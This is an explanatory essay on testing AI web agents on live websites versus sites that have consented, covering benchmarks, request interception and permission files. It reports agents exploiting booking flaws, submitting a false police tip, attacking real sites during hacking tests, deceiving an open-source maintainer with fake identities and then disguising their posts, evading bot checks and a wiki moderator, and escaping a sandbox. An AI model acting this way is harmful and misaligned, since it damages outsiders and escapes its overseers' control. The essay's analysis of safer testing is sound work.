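# Testing AI agents on websites that have agreed to it

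## Why AI agents are tested on websites, and what asking first would mean

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself. Web agents search, fill in forms, book and buy on a person's behalf by operating a browser or sending requests to websites. Their developers need to know how often they succeed and what goes wrong when they fail, so they often test them on live sites, meaning working websites with real users, data and consequences. Many of these tests are uninvited, meaning that nobody asked the people who run the sites. The alternative is to test only on sites whose operators have agreed to it, with or without a fee.

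### From instruction to final click

Suppose someone tells an agent to book a table for four at an Italian restaurant near the station, on Friday at about half past seven. The agent consists of a language model and software that controls a browser. The software gives the model the instruction and the current page, either as a screenshot or as a structured list of the page's elements. The model returns one action, such as typing "Italian" into a search box. The software carries it out and sends the model the resulting page. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes web agents as systems that plan and act repeatedly until the task is done.

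Booking one table might take thirty rounds of this. The agent opens a few restaurants' pages, reads menus and opening hours, chooses a restaurant, picks a date and sets the party size to four. The restaurant has tables at 6.45 and 8.15, both 45 minutes from the requested "about half past seven". The agent takes 8.15, types in a name and a phone number, and clicks "Confirm".

Nearly everything the agent does before that click is reading. The restaurant's server sends out pages, and nothing on it changes except for a new line in its traffic log. The click is a write action, which means it changes something on the site's servers, such as an order, a booking, a message or an edit. Other diners can no longer book the 8.15 slot, and the restaurant's staff lay a table. A write can also happen before the last click. Some booking systems hold a slot for a few minutes as soon as a visitor selects it,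 so an agent that gives up when asked for a phone number may still have kept a real diner from getting the table.

Much of what people want agents to do involves write actions, such as making bookings, and mistakes in these actions can do harm. TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) describes an agent that found no free place in the class its user wanted and exploited a flaw in the live booking system to jump the queue. A developer would want to discover that tendency before its customers do, but a gym would prefer that the developer not use the gym's own system to discover it.

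### Evaluation and training

An evaluation measures how well an agent does on a set of tasks. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, divide it into a task, an environment and a grader. The task gives the agent an objective. The environment is the set of actions the agent can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do, in this case a website. The grader decides whether the agent met the objective, and can be a program, another model or, in some evaluations, a person. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the agent has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates on a clone of the lodging site Airbnb, and the grader checks its answer.

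The usual result is a success rate, the number of tasks passed divided by the number attempted, and it depends heavily on the details of the test. Akkil and colleagues audited WebVoyager, a widely used set of 643 tasks on 15 live sites, and rewrote it as a stricter set of 535. OpenAI had reported that Operator, its browser agent, scored 87% on the original; on the new version it scored 68.6%. The gap does not prove the earlier figure wrong, because the new set drops questions that a model could answer from memory and counts a task as failed if the agent finishes it on some other website. The choice of sites also matters. Operator's scores on the new set ranged from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com, so an evaluation with only sites like Apple's would have made the same agent look flawless.

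The audit also found a task that told the agent to "book" a highly rated hotel near the Louvre, though the people who set it usually wanted the agent only to find one. An agent that took the word literally, and had a way to pay, could have reserved a real room. Akkil and colleagues changed "book" to "find", so that the agent only had to read the site. Most live-site evaluations deliberately keep to tasks that only involve reading. Of those compared in *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), only *ClawBench* itself centres on tasks such as purchases and reservations.

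Training uses the same components as an evaluation, but for a different purpose. In reinforcement learning, the method Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly had in mind, the model attempts a task, the grader scores the attempt, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the model's weights. These are the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and they stay fixed during an evaluation.

The difference matters to a site's operator chiefly because training brings far more visits than evaluation. Some common training algorithms learn by comparing several attempts at one task, so they learn nothing if every attempt fails. Several interviewees therefore wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A typical site has 35 of the 535 tasks above. One evaluation run would bring that site 35 visits, while a training run with 64 attempts per task would bring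 it 2,240. An operator's agreement to evaluation can therefore hardly be taken as agreement to training. Commercial demand is also greater for training. An employee of one company that builds such environments told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumbered requests for benchmarking by perhaps 10 or 20 to one.

Both training and evaluation have sent agents to outside sites. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a continuing review of its agents' internet use "during training and evaluation". The next month OpenAI said it would stop giving its frontier models internet access during training. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, links the decision to a series of incidents. Kitson (2026), in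 *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that the models now work with a stored version of the web.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) discloses, among other things, that its model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact. It has still cut live web access for internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

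These retreats lower the risk to outsiders, but they also limit what developers can test. A stored copy of a restaurant's pages still shows the menu but has no reservation system behind it, so developers can't use it to check whether an agent books the right table.

### Four places to test

A replica is an imitation of a website on which agents can act without affecting the original. It usually runs inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching outside systems. A developer that wants to test how an agent makes bookings has four places to do it.

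- On a replica in a sandbox, the tester can reset everything, repeat a run as often as it likes and let the agent press any button. The tester carries nearly all the risk, and outsiders come into it only if the agent gets out.
- On a live site of its own, the developer has real traffic and a full view of what the agent changed on the server. The risk stays with the developer and with its customers.
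- On a consenting site, a live site whose operator has agreed to defined tests, the tester gets somebody else's real website and can ask the operator what the server recorded. The operator takes on a risk that it knows about and can limit, but bystanders, such as the restaurant's other diners, share that risk without having agreed to anything.
- On a live site that nobody asked, the tester has its pick of the web, with no negotiation and no chance for the operator to tidy up beforehand. The operator and the site's users carry the risk, usually without knowing it.

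Agents would not need to be tested on real websites if replicas were good enough. Akkil and colleagues list what simulated sites tend to lack: elaborate date pickers, pages that load more content as the visitor scrolls, pop-up banners, and content embedded from other sites. Any of these can stop an agent on a real booking page. A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that builders have an AI write the clone and barely check it. Better replicas exist, but a replica of a complex product can cost up to about $300,000. Sandboxes have also failed to contain the systems tested in them. Masnick and Moody, in their posts on agents for the news site Techdirt, recount how an OpenAI system broke out of one during testing in the summer of 2026 and hacked the AI repository Hugging Face.

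Live sites also have drawbacks for testing. They change from week to week, they show different pages in different countries, and tasks with fixed dates expire. Akkil and colleagues cite a disagreement rate of 20 to 40% between automatic graders and a human grader on the original WebVoyager. An operator's consent does not solve any of these problems by itself, but an operator who takes part could warn the tester before a redesign or confirm that a booking arrived.

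Testing on one's own site is the least discussed of the four, probably because few developers run the right kind of site. Google is a partial exception, since it makes a browser agent, Project Mariner, and also runs Google Flights, one of WebVoyager's 15 sites. An AI company without a travel business or a shop would have to start one or find a partner.

Uninvited testing also carries legal risk for the people behind the agent. According to posts by Masnick and Moody, the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled in August 2026 that under the federal hacking law a person, not the agent, does the "accessing". They say the difficulty is working out which person.

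### Asking, objecting and keeping quiet

Asking first makes testing opt-in, so no test takes place until the site's operator agrees. Archive-It, a web archiving service, runs its trials of new features this way. Members of its beta programme get an email before each round, choose whether to take part, and can ask to have the feature switched off at any point. Being able to withdraw matters as much as the initial consent, since an operator may not understand what it has agreed to until a test is under way.

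Under an opt-out arrangement, tests take place unless the website's operator objects. Publishers of printed telephone directories worked this way, listing a household's number unless the household asked them not to. Search engines also visit websites by default, but an operator can put up a file called robots.txt that lists the pages to avoid.

Standing permission is a published policy that allows anyone to test within stated limits. For example, when a museum sign permits photography without flash, visitors can take photos without asking and know not to use flash. In computer security, companies publish vulnerability disclosure policies, which set out what strangers may probe and how to report what they find. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a similar policy for agents, a machine-readable file named agent-permissions.json in which a website's operator would state which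 interactions it allows. According to the paper, operators who have no way to state this increasingly resort to blocking all automated visitors, including useful ones.

Testers mostly don't need permission for an agent to read public web pages at about the pace of a human visitor, since nobody asks before reading such pages. This reasoning fails for write actions, such as submitting a form. A restaurant that puts a booking form online invites strangers to fill it in, but only if they might come and eat. A test booking uses up a table that one of them could have had.

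A website that is open to the public has not necessarily agreed to be used for testing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and perform them, and the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Police want tips from the public, but they had not agreed to receive invented ones.

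Silence is even weaker evidence of consent, because a test visit may look like any other and operators can't object to visits they don't notice. Some operators had already set rules. Huamani and Burke report that the evaluation lab Transluce found agents on US government sites "sometimes violating explicit usage policies", though Transluce could not clearly trace all of the activity to OpenAI. They also describe a much milder case, in which OpenAI's agents read public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and, by OpenAI's account, altered nothing. Asking first would have prevented very little harm to the SEC. The case for asking is strongest when agents add or change information on a site, or visit in large numbers.

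### Whether consenting sites could take over

It is not yet known whether consenting sites can replace the sites on which developers have been testing agents without asking, or how much that would cost. One willing restaurant's site would not be enough. Developers would need a site panel, a standing group of consenting sites on which they could run many evaluations.

As of December 2026, no organisation is known to recruit a broad range of websites and pay them to host agent evaluations.

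The closest existing practice to asking first is a one-to-one partnership between an AI lab and another company. Barber and Denain point to OpenAI's work with Shopify and Stripe on shopping, and to Anthropic's with Benchling on biology. They think it likely that the partner companies often help build environments or tasks, but the terms are private. These deals suit large software firms whose products an AI lab wants its agents to handle well, but a neighbourhood restaurant has no obvious way to get one. Not every large firm is willing, either. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and has blocked most AI agents from its site.

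Other programmes include some of these elements. Loop11, which sells usability testing, offers its customers, the site owners, a panel of AI browser agents to try out their websites. Google's *Join the early preview program* lets developers sign up to experiment with unreleased browser features by building prototypes locally. One of these features, WebMCP, lets a site offer its functions to agents directly. Northeastern University's *Join the study* combines consent and payment by offering volunteers $10 to keep a browser extension installed for ten days while it collects data on their browsing. However, its participants are people, and the researchers need nothing from the operators of the websites the participants visit.

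## What has happened on sites that were not asked

There are three ways AI agents end up on sites that have not agreed to testing. Some testers, such as the makers of benchmarks, choose the sites and send the agent there. Others give the agent an open-ended goal and let it decide which sites to use and whom to contact. Sometimes an agent in a test or training run acts on sites where nobody meant it to act. An opt-in rule restricts whoever picks the site, so it is most effective against benchmarks that use sites without permission and least effective when an agent acts on a site nobody intended.

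### Benchmarks that pick their sites

Besides WebVoyager, Zhang and colleagues list live-site benchmarks including Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 read-only tasks on 136 sites, and EconWebArena, which has 360 tasks on 82 sites. Their own benchmark, ClawBench, has 153 tasks on 144 live sites, where agents shop, make bookings, apply for jobs and write reviews.

Zhang and colleagues found these tasks by asking participants to list websites they regularly used and propose realistic things to do there that involved submitting information. One task is to order a Pad Thai on Uber Eats with the note "no peanuts", and another is to set up a meeting poll on the scheduling site Doodle. The agent acts for an invented person called Alex Green, who has a home address, a CV, a fake payment card and a new disposable email address for each run.

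ClawBench uses final-request interception to keep agents from placing real food orders that someone would have to prepare. When a visitor clicks "Place order", the browser sends the site's server a request containing the order details, and no order exists until that request arrives. The benchmark lets the agent do everything up to the click, then blocks the request before it reaches the server.

1. A person completes the task in the same browser set-up that the agents will use, and notes which request would commit it: the address it goes to, its type, and the fields it has to contain.
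2. The agent attempts the task in a fresh browser, while monitoring software compares every outgoing request with that description.
3. If a request matches, the software saves a copy, blocks the request before it reaches the site and ends the run.
4. Another model grades the run as a pass or a fail, comparing the saved request and a full recording of the session with the person's.

In the human runs, the software blocked the final request every time and never blocked ordinary browsing. The grader agreed with a human reviewer on 93% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85% of GPT-5.4's.

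The method needs a single request that commits the task, so Zhang and colleagues dropped tasks that had none. They excluded workflows with several irreversible steps in a row, uncontrolled changes to account settings, and payments or subscriptions they could not safely intercept. They also left out sites that require a phone code or a government ID, sites that block visitors from some countries, and tasks that only involve looking something up. ClawBench therefore tests only write actions that a tester can stop from outside without the site's help.

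#### What gets through

Everything before the final request reaches the site as usual, so the site's server sends pages, runs searches and receives whatever the agent submits along the way. Zhang and colleagues checked what other requests were sent during the 1,224 runs in their first report, in which eight models each attempted all 153 tasks. Excluding the final requests, the browsers sent 177,687 requests of the types that can change something on a server. Advertising and tracking made up 57.1%, and technical traffic such as bot checks and data look-ups another 41.5%. About 0.7%, or some 1,240 requests, were for logging in. Smaller shares updated shopping carts or checked form entries. The remaining 464 requests contained words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment". On manual inspection, these turned out to be preliminary steps, and none had committed anything irreversible.

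Irreversibility is a lenient standard for whoever runs the site, because an abandoned checkout can still tie up a seat or a table for a while, and an invented customer's account may stay in the database for good. Zhang and colleagues are inconsistent about accounts on the project's page. They write in one answer that the software blocks account creation by default, and in another that agents normally register during the run. In at least one published case, the model Qwen 3.5 created an account on Doodle just before the software blocked its poll.

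The interceptor also accounts for less of the safety than its description suggests. The success rates imply that about 215 of the 1,224 runs passed, but the interceptor fired in only 111, so something else ended at least 100 successful runs. This is partly because, for tasks behind a payment wall, Zhang and colleagues give the software a pattern that no request can match, so it intercepts nothing and the session runs until time is up. The Pad Thai order has such a pattern, even though the same page describes the interceptor as catching it. The grader's instructions for paid tasks say to expect the agent to try the card and the payment to fail. On these tasks, the restaurant avoids preparing an unwanted order mostly because Alex Green's card isn't real.

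Agents also sometimes go to sites other than the one they were assigned. In some runs, an agent that was supposed to use Uber Eats went to a competitor. In another, an agent that was supposed to submit a rental application on the property site Zillow instead sent a contact message on another listings site, viewit.ca. The interceptor for the Zillow task was set to detect a request to Zillow, so it could not have recognised a message sent anywhere else.

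#### The scores

In the first report, from April 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of the eight models, completing 33.3% of the tasks, while Qwen 3.5 completed 26.1% and GPT-5.4 only 6.5%. Sixty-eight tasks were not solved by any model, and no task was solved by all eight. Some agents gave up early, some ran into bot checks, and some filled in everything correctly but never pressed the last button, a kind of failure that a read-only benchmark cannot reveal.

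Scores have since risen a lot. By June 2026 Zhang and colleagues listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 61.4% on the same 153 tasks. Most of the improvement came from a different harness, the software that connects a model to the browser. With the new harness, the original leader, Sonnet 4.6, went from 33.3% to 56.9%, and GPT-5.4 went from 6.5% to 25.5%. Zhang and colleagues also report a newer set of 130 tasks on 63 platforms. On that set, the top listed model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 44.6% of the tasks under a lenient grader and 24.6% under a strict one that counts anything ambiguous as a failure. Newer models have come out since then.

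As agents get better, sites depend more on the interceptor. The interceptor fired in 9.1% of the runs in the first report. On the newer set, 54.6% of Opus 4.7's runs reached a matching final request, so in more than half of the runs only the tester's software kept a false order, application or review from reaching the site.

#### What the ethics statement leaves out

In a passage of their ethics statement headed "Consent and Website Interaction", Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that agents load pages and interact with live services before the blocked request. They ask researchers to respect website policies, avoid heavy automated traffic, and not extend the benchmark to tasks that create real obligations. Despite the heading, they do not mention asking the sites for consent or telling them about the testing.

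Some of the sites had signalled fairly clearly that they did not want automated visitors. Zillow presented the model GLM-5 with a check meant to keep them out. GLM-5 correctly identified the check, kept trying to get past it, and then left for viewit.ca. The benchmark rewards this persistence, since its grading instructions require an agent that meets a bot check to attempt it, and fail the agent if it does not succeed. Those instructions are hard to reconcile with the paper's ethics section, where Zhang and colleagues write that they do not intend the benchmark for bypassing anti-bot systems or terms of service.

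The harm from these tests is probably very small. The agent runs in the first report average eight or nine per site, and a large shop would not notice nine abandoned carts. But anyone can install the public benchmark with one command, and a full run with the most expensive of the original eight models cost about $1,150. No tester knows how many runs a site receives from all the others, and the site's operator cannot find out.

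An opt-in rule would work for nearly all testing of this kind. The tester lists the sites in advance, so it can ask their operators first and drop those that refuse or don't reply. The drawback is that the rule would restrict the choice of tasks. ClawBench uses sites that its participants really use, and a list of only those that agreed would look different. The rule would also need additional measures for agents that leave the listed sites, since Zillow's consent would not have covered viewit.ca, which was never on the list.

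### Open-ended goals

In April 2025, the US non-profit Sage began AI Village, a public experiment that gave four AI agents a computer, a group chat and the goal of raising as much money for charity as they could. Sage has kept the experiment running with different models and goals. Nobody gives the agents a list of websites, because the point of the experiment is to let them decide for themselves what the goal requires.

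Incidents on sites that had not agreed to testing often seem to have involved email. Over two weeks in the autumn of 2025, four Claude models sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, according to Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. Most of the emails contained factual errors or inventions. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so many of the emails presumably reached no one.

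On Christmas Day the agents' goal was "Do random acts of kindness". GPT-5.2 thanked the Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches research computing. Claude Opus 4.5 thanked famous programmers. It wrote to Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, then found an address for Rob Pike, one of the creators of the programming language Go, and sent him six paragraphs of appreciation. Pike responded publicly, with a lot of swearing, that he could not remember when he had last been so angry.

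Simon Willison, a software developer who reconstructed the episode from the project's logs, thought the experiment was an interesting test of the models but objected to its wasting the time of people who had nothing to do with it. Sage had already discussed the errors in the autumn emails, but Willison thought this missed the point, because agents will obviously make mistakes. His concern was that Sage let them write to strangers without a person reading the messages first, and he argued that the decision to take up a stranger's time should stay with a human.

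Adam Binksmith, one of AI Village's creators, answered that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so the team had not really grappled with the question. That day the team changed the agents' standing instructions to prohibit unsolicited emails. He added that it should probably have done so when the agents first started writing to organisations. But he defended giving them email accounts, because Sage wants to know how well agents can run a merchandise shop or organise an event in person, which requires dealing with the outside world. He expected the emails to have wasted very little time.

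He is likely right about the amount, since reading and deleting a thank-you note takes seconds. But Pike's anger suggests that people don't judge such contact by time alone, and Binksmith conceded that the reaction was more negative than his team would have predicted.

Willison first thought an instruction was a weak remedy, since Sage could have switched off the agents' email accounts. He then realised that the agents had free use of a computer with a browser and could have signed up for another email service. The instruction was therefore needed either way, but it works only if the agents follow it.

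An opt-in rule for websites would only partly have prevented the emails, because the website involved was Gmail. If Sage had asked Google, and Google had agreed to host the experiment, Pike would still have received the same message. He was a bystander, and an operator cannot consent for everyone its service can reach. A rule that protected him would have to cover recipients as well as sites, for example by letting the agents write only to people who had volunteered to hear from them. Volunteers could easily stand in for the recipients of thank-you notes, but they would be less useful as customers of a merchandise shop, where the interesting question is whether strangers buy anything.

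An open-ended task can also be easy to restrict to consenting sites. The model that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police was making up its own tasks, but on pages from a selection that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had drawn the pages from a list of consenting sites, the police would not have received the tip, though the pages would have been less varied.

### Tests and training runs that stray

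The most serious incidents of 2026 happened on sites and services that no tester had picked. Two of them began as tests of hacking ability. Developers often switch off a model's usual safeguards for these tests to see what it can do.

#### A fictional company with a real address

Irregular is a security company that runs such tests for AI developers. In its exercises, a model attacks an invented company on a simulated network and looks for hidden information. Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but OpenAI (2026) explains that a configuration error gave them access.

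The fictional company's name happened to be a real domain. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers normally check fictional names against existing companies and websites, but the check missed this domain because it was obscure. The models also had the simulated target's internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs they stayed within the simulation. In a handful of runs, they went to the real site and attacked it as though it were part of the exercise.

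The attack succeeded when a model exploited what OpenAI calls a basic security vulnerability, then found and used login credentials. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, reports that models gained access to a production database, which the company used for its actual business, and that in another case a model targeted a different site with a somewhat similar name. According to Semafor, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests.

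Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July 2026, paused the evaluations and began repairs. The affected parties were also notified. OpenAI reported on 4 August that Irregular had found no impact beyond the site's own data, though the audit was still going on. OpenAI gives no date for the intrusion, so it is unclear how long the site's owner went without knowing about it.

An opt-in rule would not have helped here. Irregular did not plan to test on any outside site, so it had nobody to ask and would have passed any check of its paperwork. Isolating the test network from the internet would have protected the site's owner. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests.

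#### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The agents were supposed to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. In 10 of 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, they also took 19 actions against real people and organisations (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, although most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent.

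In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused. The agent also tried to send files directly to real people for them or their AI coding tools to run. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but added that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was vigilant.

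The agents went so far partly because the task was hard and, in some runs, because a mistake in the instructions led them to believe it could not be solved within the rules. But agents sometimes did the same when the instructions were correct. AISI had also not told them to keep away from outsiders. With earlier models, it had not been clear that this instruction was needed.

AISI responded quickly by the standards of that summer. Nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran, but AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff stopped everything within about an hour. AISI told GitHub, the code-hosting platform where much of the activity took place, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and inform the users the agents had dealt with. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August.

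#### A wiki in Germany

In the third incident, OpenAI's agents were working on what looks like a web research benchmark, not a hacking exercise, and had to find facts online within a time limit. They were supposed to have only controlled access to the web, but they discovered that they could edit certain old wikis and began leaving answers there for one another. Willison (2026) sets out the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, drawing on an investigation by Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen.

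The agents started posting on DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers, on 24 May 2026. A moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. The moderator kept deleting pages in alphabetical order, and the agents responded by making backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". The activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down, but there was one last burst at the start of July.

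For a month, one person cleaned up after many AI agents with no way of knowing whose they were. The public found out from outside investigators and the press on 4 September, more than three months after the first posts. OpenAI had known for weeks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency around unintended AI* (2026). The company confirmed the incident on 5 September and said it needed to expand its disclosure practices.

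Researchers identified at least 12 more sites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had done things they were not authorised to do, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. Agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, and requested a single news page on Vanderbilt University's site tens of thousands of times. The researchers believed that these agents had permission from their developer to use the web, unlike the ones that broke out and attacked Hugging Face.

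#### Looking up school counsellors

An agent with a reading task may end up writing, as happened on the wiki, or attacking the site it is supposed to read, as Transluce found. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes three attempts in May and June 2026 to break into public data sources: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. In each case the agents had an ordinary data question and had failed to answer it by normal means. The attempts were few and crude, and Cable and colleagues saw no evidence that any succeeded, though their records are incomplete. They link the Data USA and Australian attempts to the group of agents that used the wiki.

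In the case with the most requests, agents made more than 200,000 to the US Department of Education's civil rights data site on 17 June, including one rudimentary and unsuccessful hacking attempt, according to *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). The requests match a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark, about which of four states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students bullied or harassed over race. Answering it takes eight figures, two for each state.

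Cable and colleagues also found aggressive activity on the websites of the White House, several federal departments, and agencies in five states. They found no case of agents obtaining anything that was not already public. They told the Department of Education about the attempted hack on 25 September, 100 days after it happened, and a spokesperson said the department had seen no effect on its services.

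This case differs from the other runs that strayed because somebody picked the site. The DeepSearchQA question names the department's website and includes an instruction to use its data. Whoever ran the benchmark could have read the task and asked the department for permission. The department might well have agreed to a few hundred look-ups, or offered the whole dataset as a file. It would at least have known whom to contact when the requests started. An opt-in rule could therefore have helped with the 200,000 requests, provided that the tester read the tasks and set a limit on volume.

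Asking for permission could not have helped the German moderator in the same way. No task sent the agents to DSEWiki, and a developer can't ask the owner of every site an agent might visit. For the rule to protect such sites, the developer has to block the agent from every site that hasn't consented. Willison infers that OpenAI had instead tried to limit the agents mostly to reading the web, and that restriction failed. A restriction on which sites they can reach may fail too. But if it holds when the limit on editing fails, the unwanted edits land on a site whose operator knows about the test and can have it stopped.

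Limiting access in this way is a drawback for research tasks, since an agent confined to a few hundred sites is no longer searching the web. The drawback is smaller for hacking tests. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now building them into this type. Its staff will have to justify internet access each time.

A list of permitted sites would still be too coarse for a case like AISI's. Almost any list for agents that need to download tools would include GitHub, where the agent posted its malicious code. Even if GitHub had agreed to take part, the maintainer the agent tried to deceive had not. The controls would have to let agents download from GitHub but not open accounts, post code or write to anyone there.

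## What counts as a website's permission

Most websites have a milder version of GitHub's problem, because the company that runs a site rarely owns everything an agent can affect through it. A developer has to work out whom to ask for permission and what counts as giving it.

### Who can say yes

Suppose the operator of an online marketplace for second-hand furniture agrees to a test of shopping agents. Each agent has to find an oak desk for under $200, ask the seller whether it can be taken apart, buy it, and cancel the order the next morning.

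The operator can consent to whatever the test does to its own property. It can accept the extra traffic, let the tester open accounts for invented customers, exempt those accounts from its rule against automated visitors, and check its server records afterwards. If the operator sold only its own stock, its consent would cover most of the test.

But the desk belongs to a seller. Until the agent cancels, nobody else can buy it, and the seller may spend the evening answering the agent's question and wrapping the desk. If the marketplace ranks sellers by completed orders, the seller may also lose later sales because of the cancellation. The contract sellers accept when they join may well allow the operator to run tests on the site, but a clause written with new page layouts in mind is poor evidence that sellers would put up with false orders. The operator should ask sellers for permission or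 keep the agents away from their listings, for example by listing a desk that doesn't exist and having an employee play the seller.

The marketplace's customers are bystanders too. One of them may have wanted the desk, and screenshots of the pages an agent visits may leave customers' names and reviews in the developer's files. The operator can't consent on a customer's behalf to losing the chance to buy a desk, but it can arrange the test so that no customer loses that chance, and it can require the tester to delete the screenshots.

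The marketplace's operator has no authority to approve fake payments on the payment company's live system. Agents that enter one invented card after another look much like thieves checking which stolen numbers still work, and the payment company might respond by turning away the marketplace's genuine customers. Payment companies commonly offer a test mode, with card numbers that work only there, and the operator can move the test accounts onto it.

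The marketplace rents its servers from a hosting firm. Its operator can use the capacity it pays for, so a few hundred shopping agents need no further permission. A training run that sends tens of thousands of visits in an hour might trigger the firm's defences against attacks or slow service for its other customers, and hosting contracts often restrict deliberate load tests for that reason.

How much of a test the operator can consent to depends on how the operator and the tester design it. The operator can consent to nearly all of a test that uses an invented desk and test-mode payments, but to less of one that involves real sellers. Small businesses often have less control than they appear to. A restaurant may own its menu pages but rent its booking system from another firm, whose servers receive the agent's final click. The restaurant can agree to the use of its own tables, but the tester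 would also need the booking firm's agreement.

### From a public page to a signed agreement

A website operator can signal what it allows in several ways, which differ in how directly they apply to testing and whether anyone has to obey them.

The weakest signal is a page that loads without a password, since an operator can welcome visitors without welcoming tests.

#### robots.txt

Website operators have used robots.txt since 1994. The file can address a particular crawler (a program that fetches pages automatically) or all of them. Operators can ask every crawler to stay off the whole site with two short lines, but compliance is voluntary. According to *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, the large search engines have followed these files consistently, while scrapers built to collect as much data as possible often ignore them.

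The robots.txt format covers fetching pages and little else. A restaurant can't use it to allow agents to fill in its booking form but forbid them to submit it. An empty robots.txt is poor evidence of consent to anything an agent does, since the operator may have written it for search engines years before agents existed.

#### Terms of service

Terms of service can cover any behaviour, and they can form a contract. PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* reports that Amazon's terms have a section on agents, defined as software that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone, and that the terms restrict what agents may access.

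In practice, a tester who reads terms of service will mostly find refusals. Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026), in *ScrapeBench*, examined the policies of 1,895 of the world's most visited websites, leaving out adult sites, sites not mainly in English and sites that visitors from the United States can't reach. They also dropped sites that allow scraping (the automated collection of a site's content) only under certain conditions. Of the rest, 1,626 explicitly prohibited scraping, 602 of them in robots.txt and the other 1,024 only in their terms. A tester who checked only robots.txt would have missed 63% of the refusals.

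Websites have refused agents more forcefully since the summer. According to Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), which quotes the news site The Verge, in autumn 2026 Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, Delta Air Lines stopped agents from booking tickets for their users, and JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab barred agents from customers' accounts on security grounds. Yelp said it admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme. Meanwhile, Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy made deals with Meta that let Muse shop on their sites.

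These companies were deciding whether to serve other companies' agents as customers. Some that refuse might still agree to fifty test purchases on a quiet morning, particularly for a fee, but a tester can't infer that from the block, so it has to treat the block as a refusal until it has asked.

#### A permission file for agents

The proposed agent-permissions.json goes further than robots.txt because it covers actions as well as pages. The operator puts the file in a standard folder on its site, or links to a different version from a particular page. Two parts are mandatory: basic details such as the file's author and date, and a list of rules for parts of the page. The operator can add guidelines in plain English and the addresses of any interfaces it has built for programs. A rule for the restaurant's booking form might look like this:

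```json
{
  "verb": "submit_form",
  "selector": "#booking",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": {
    "human_in_the_loop": true,
    "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 5, "window_seconds": 3600 }
  }
}
```

The "verb" is the type of action, and the "selector" identifies the part of the page in the notation web designers use to style it. Under this rule, an agent may submit the booking form up to five times an hour, and only after a person confirms each booking. Other modifiers can limit the time of day or the number of simultaneous visits.

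The software that controls the agent's browser can check such a rule before every action and block any that the rule forbids, whether or not the model cooperates. The English guidelines cover behaviour that an operator can't tie to one button, such as sending unsolicited messages. The software only adds these guidelines to the model's instructions, so they work only if the model follows them. A hostile site could also use them to manipulate the agent. Nothing in the design forces developers to consult the file.

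The published design has no field for testing, but it allows new optional fields, which software may ignore if it doesn't recognise them. A "testing allowed" field could therefore work, provided that a missing or unrecognised field means testing is not allowed. If operators had to write "testing: false" to refuse, older software would ignore the line and the tests would go ahead.

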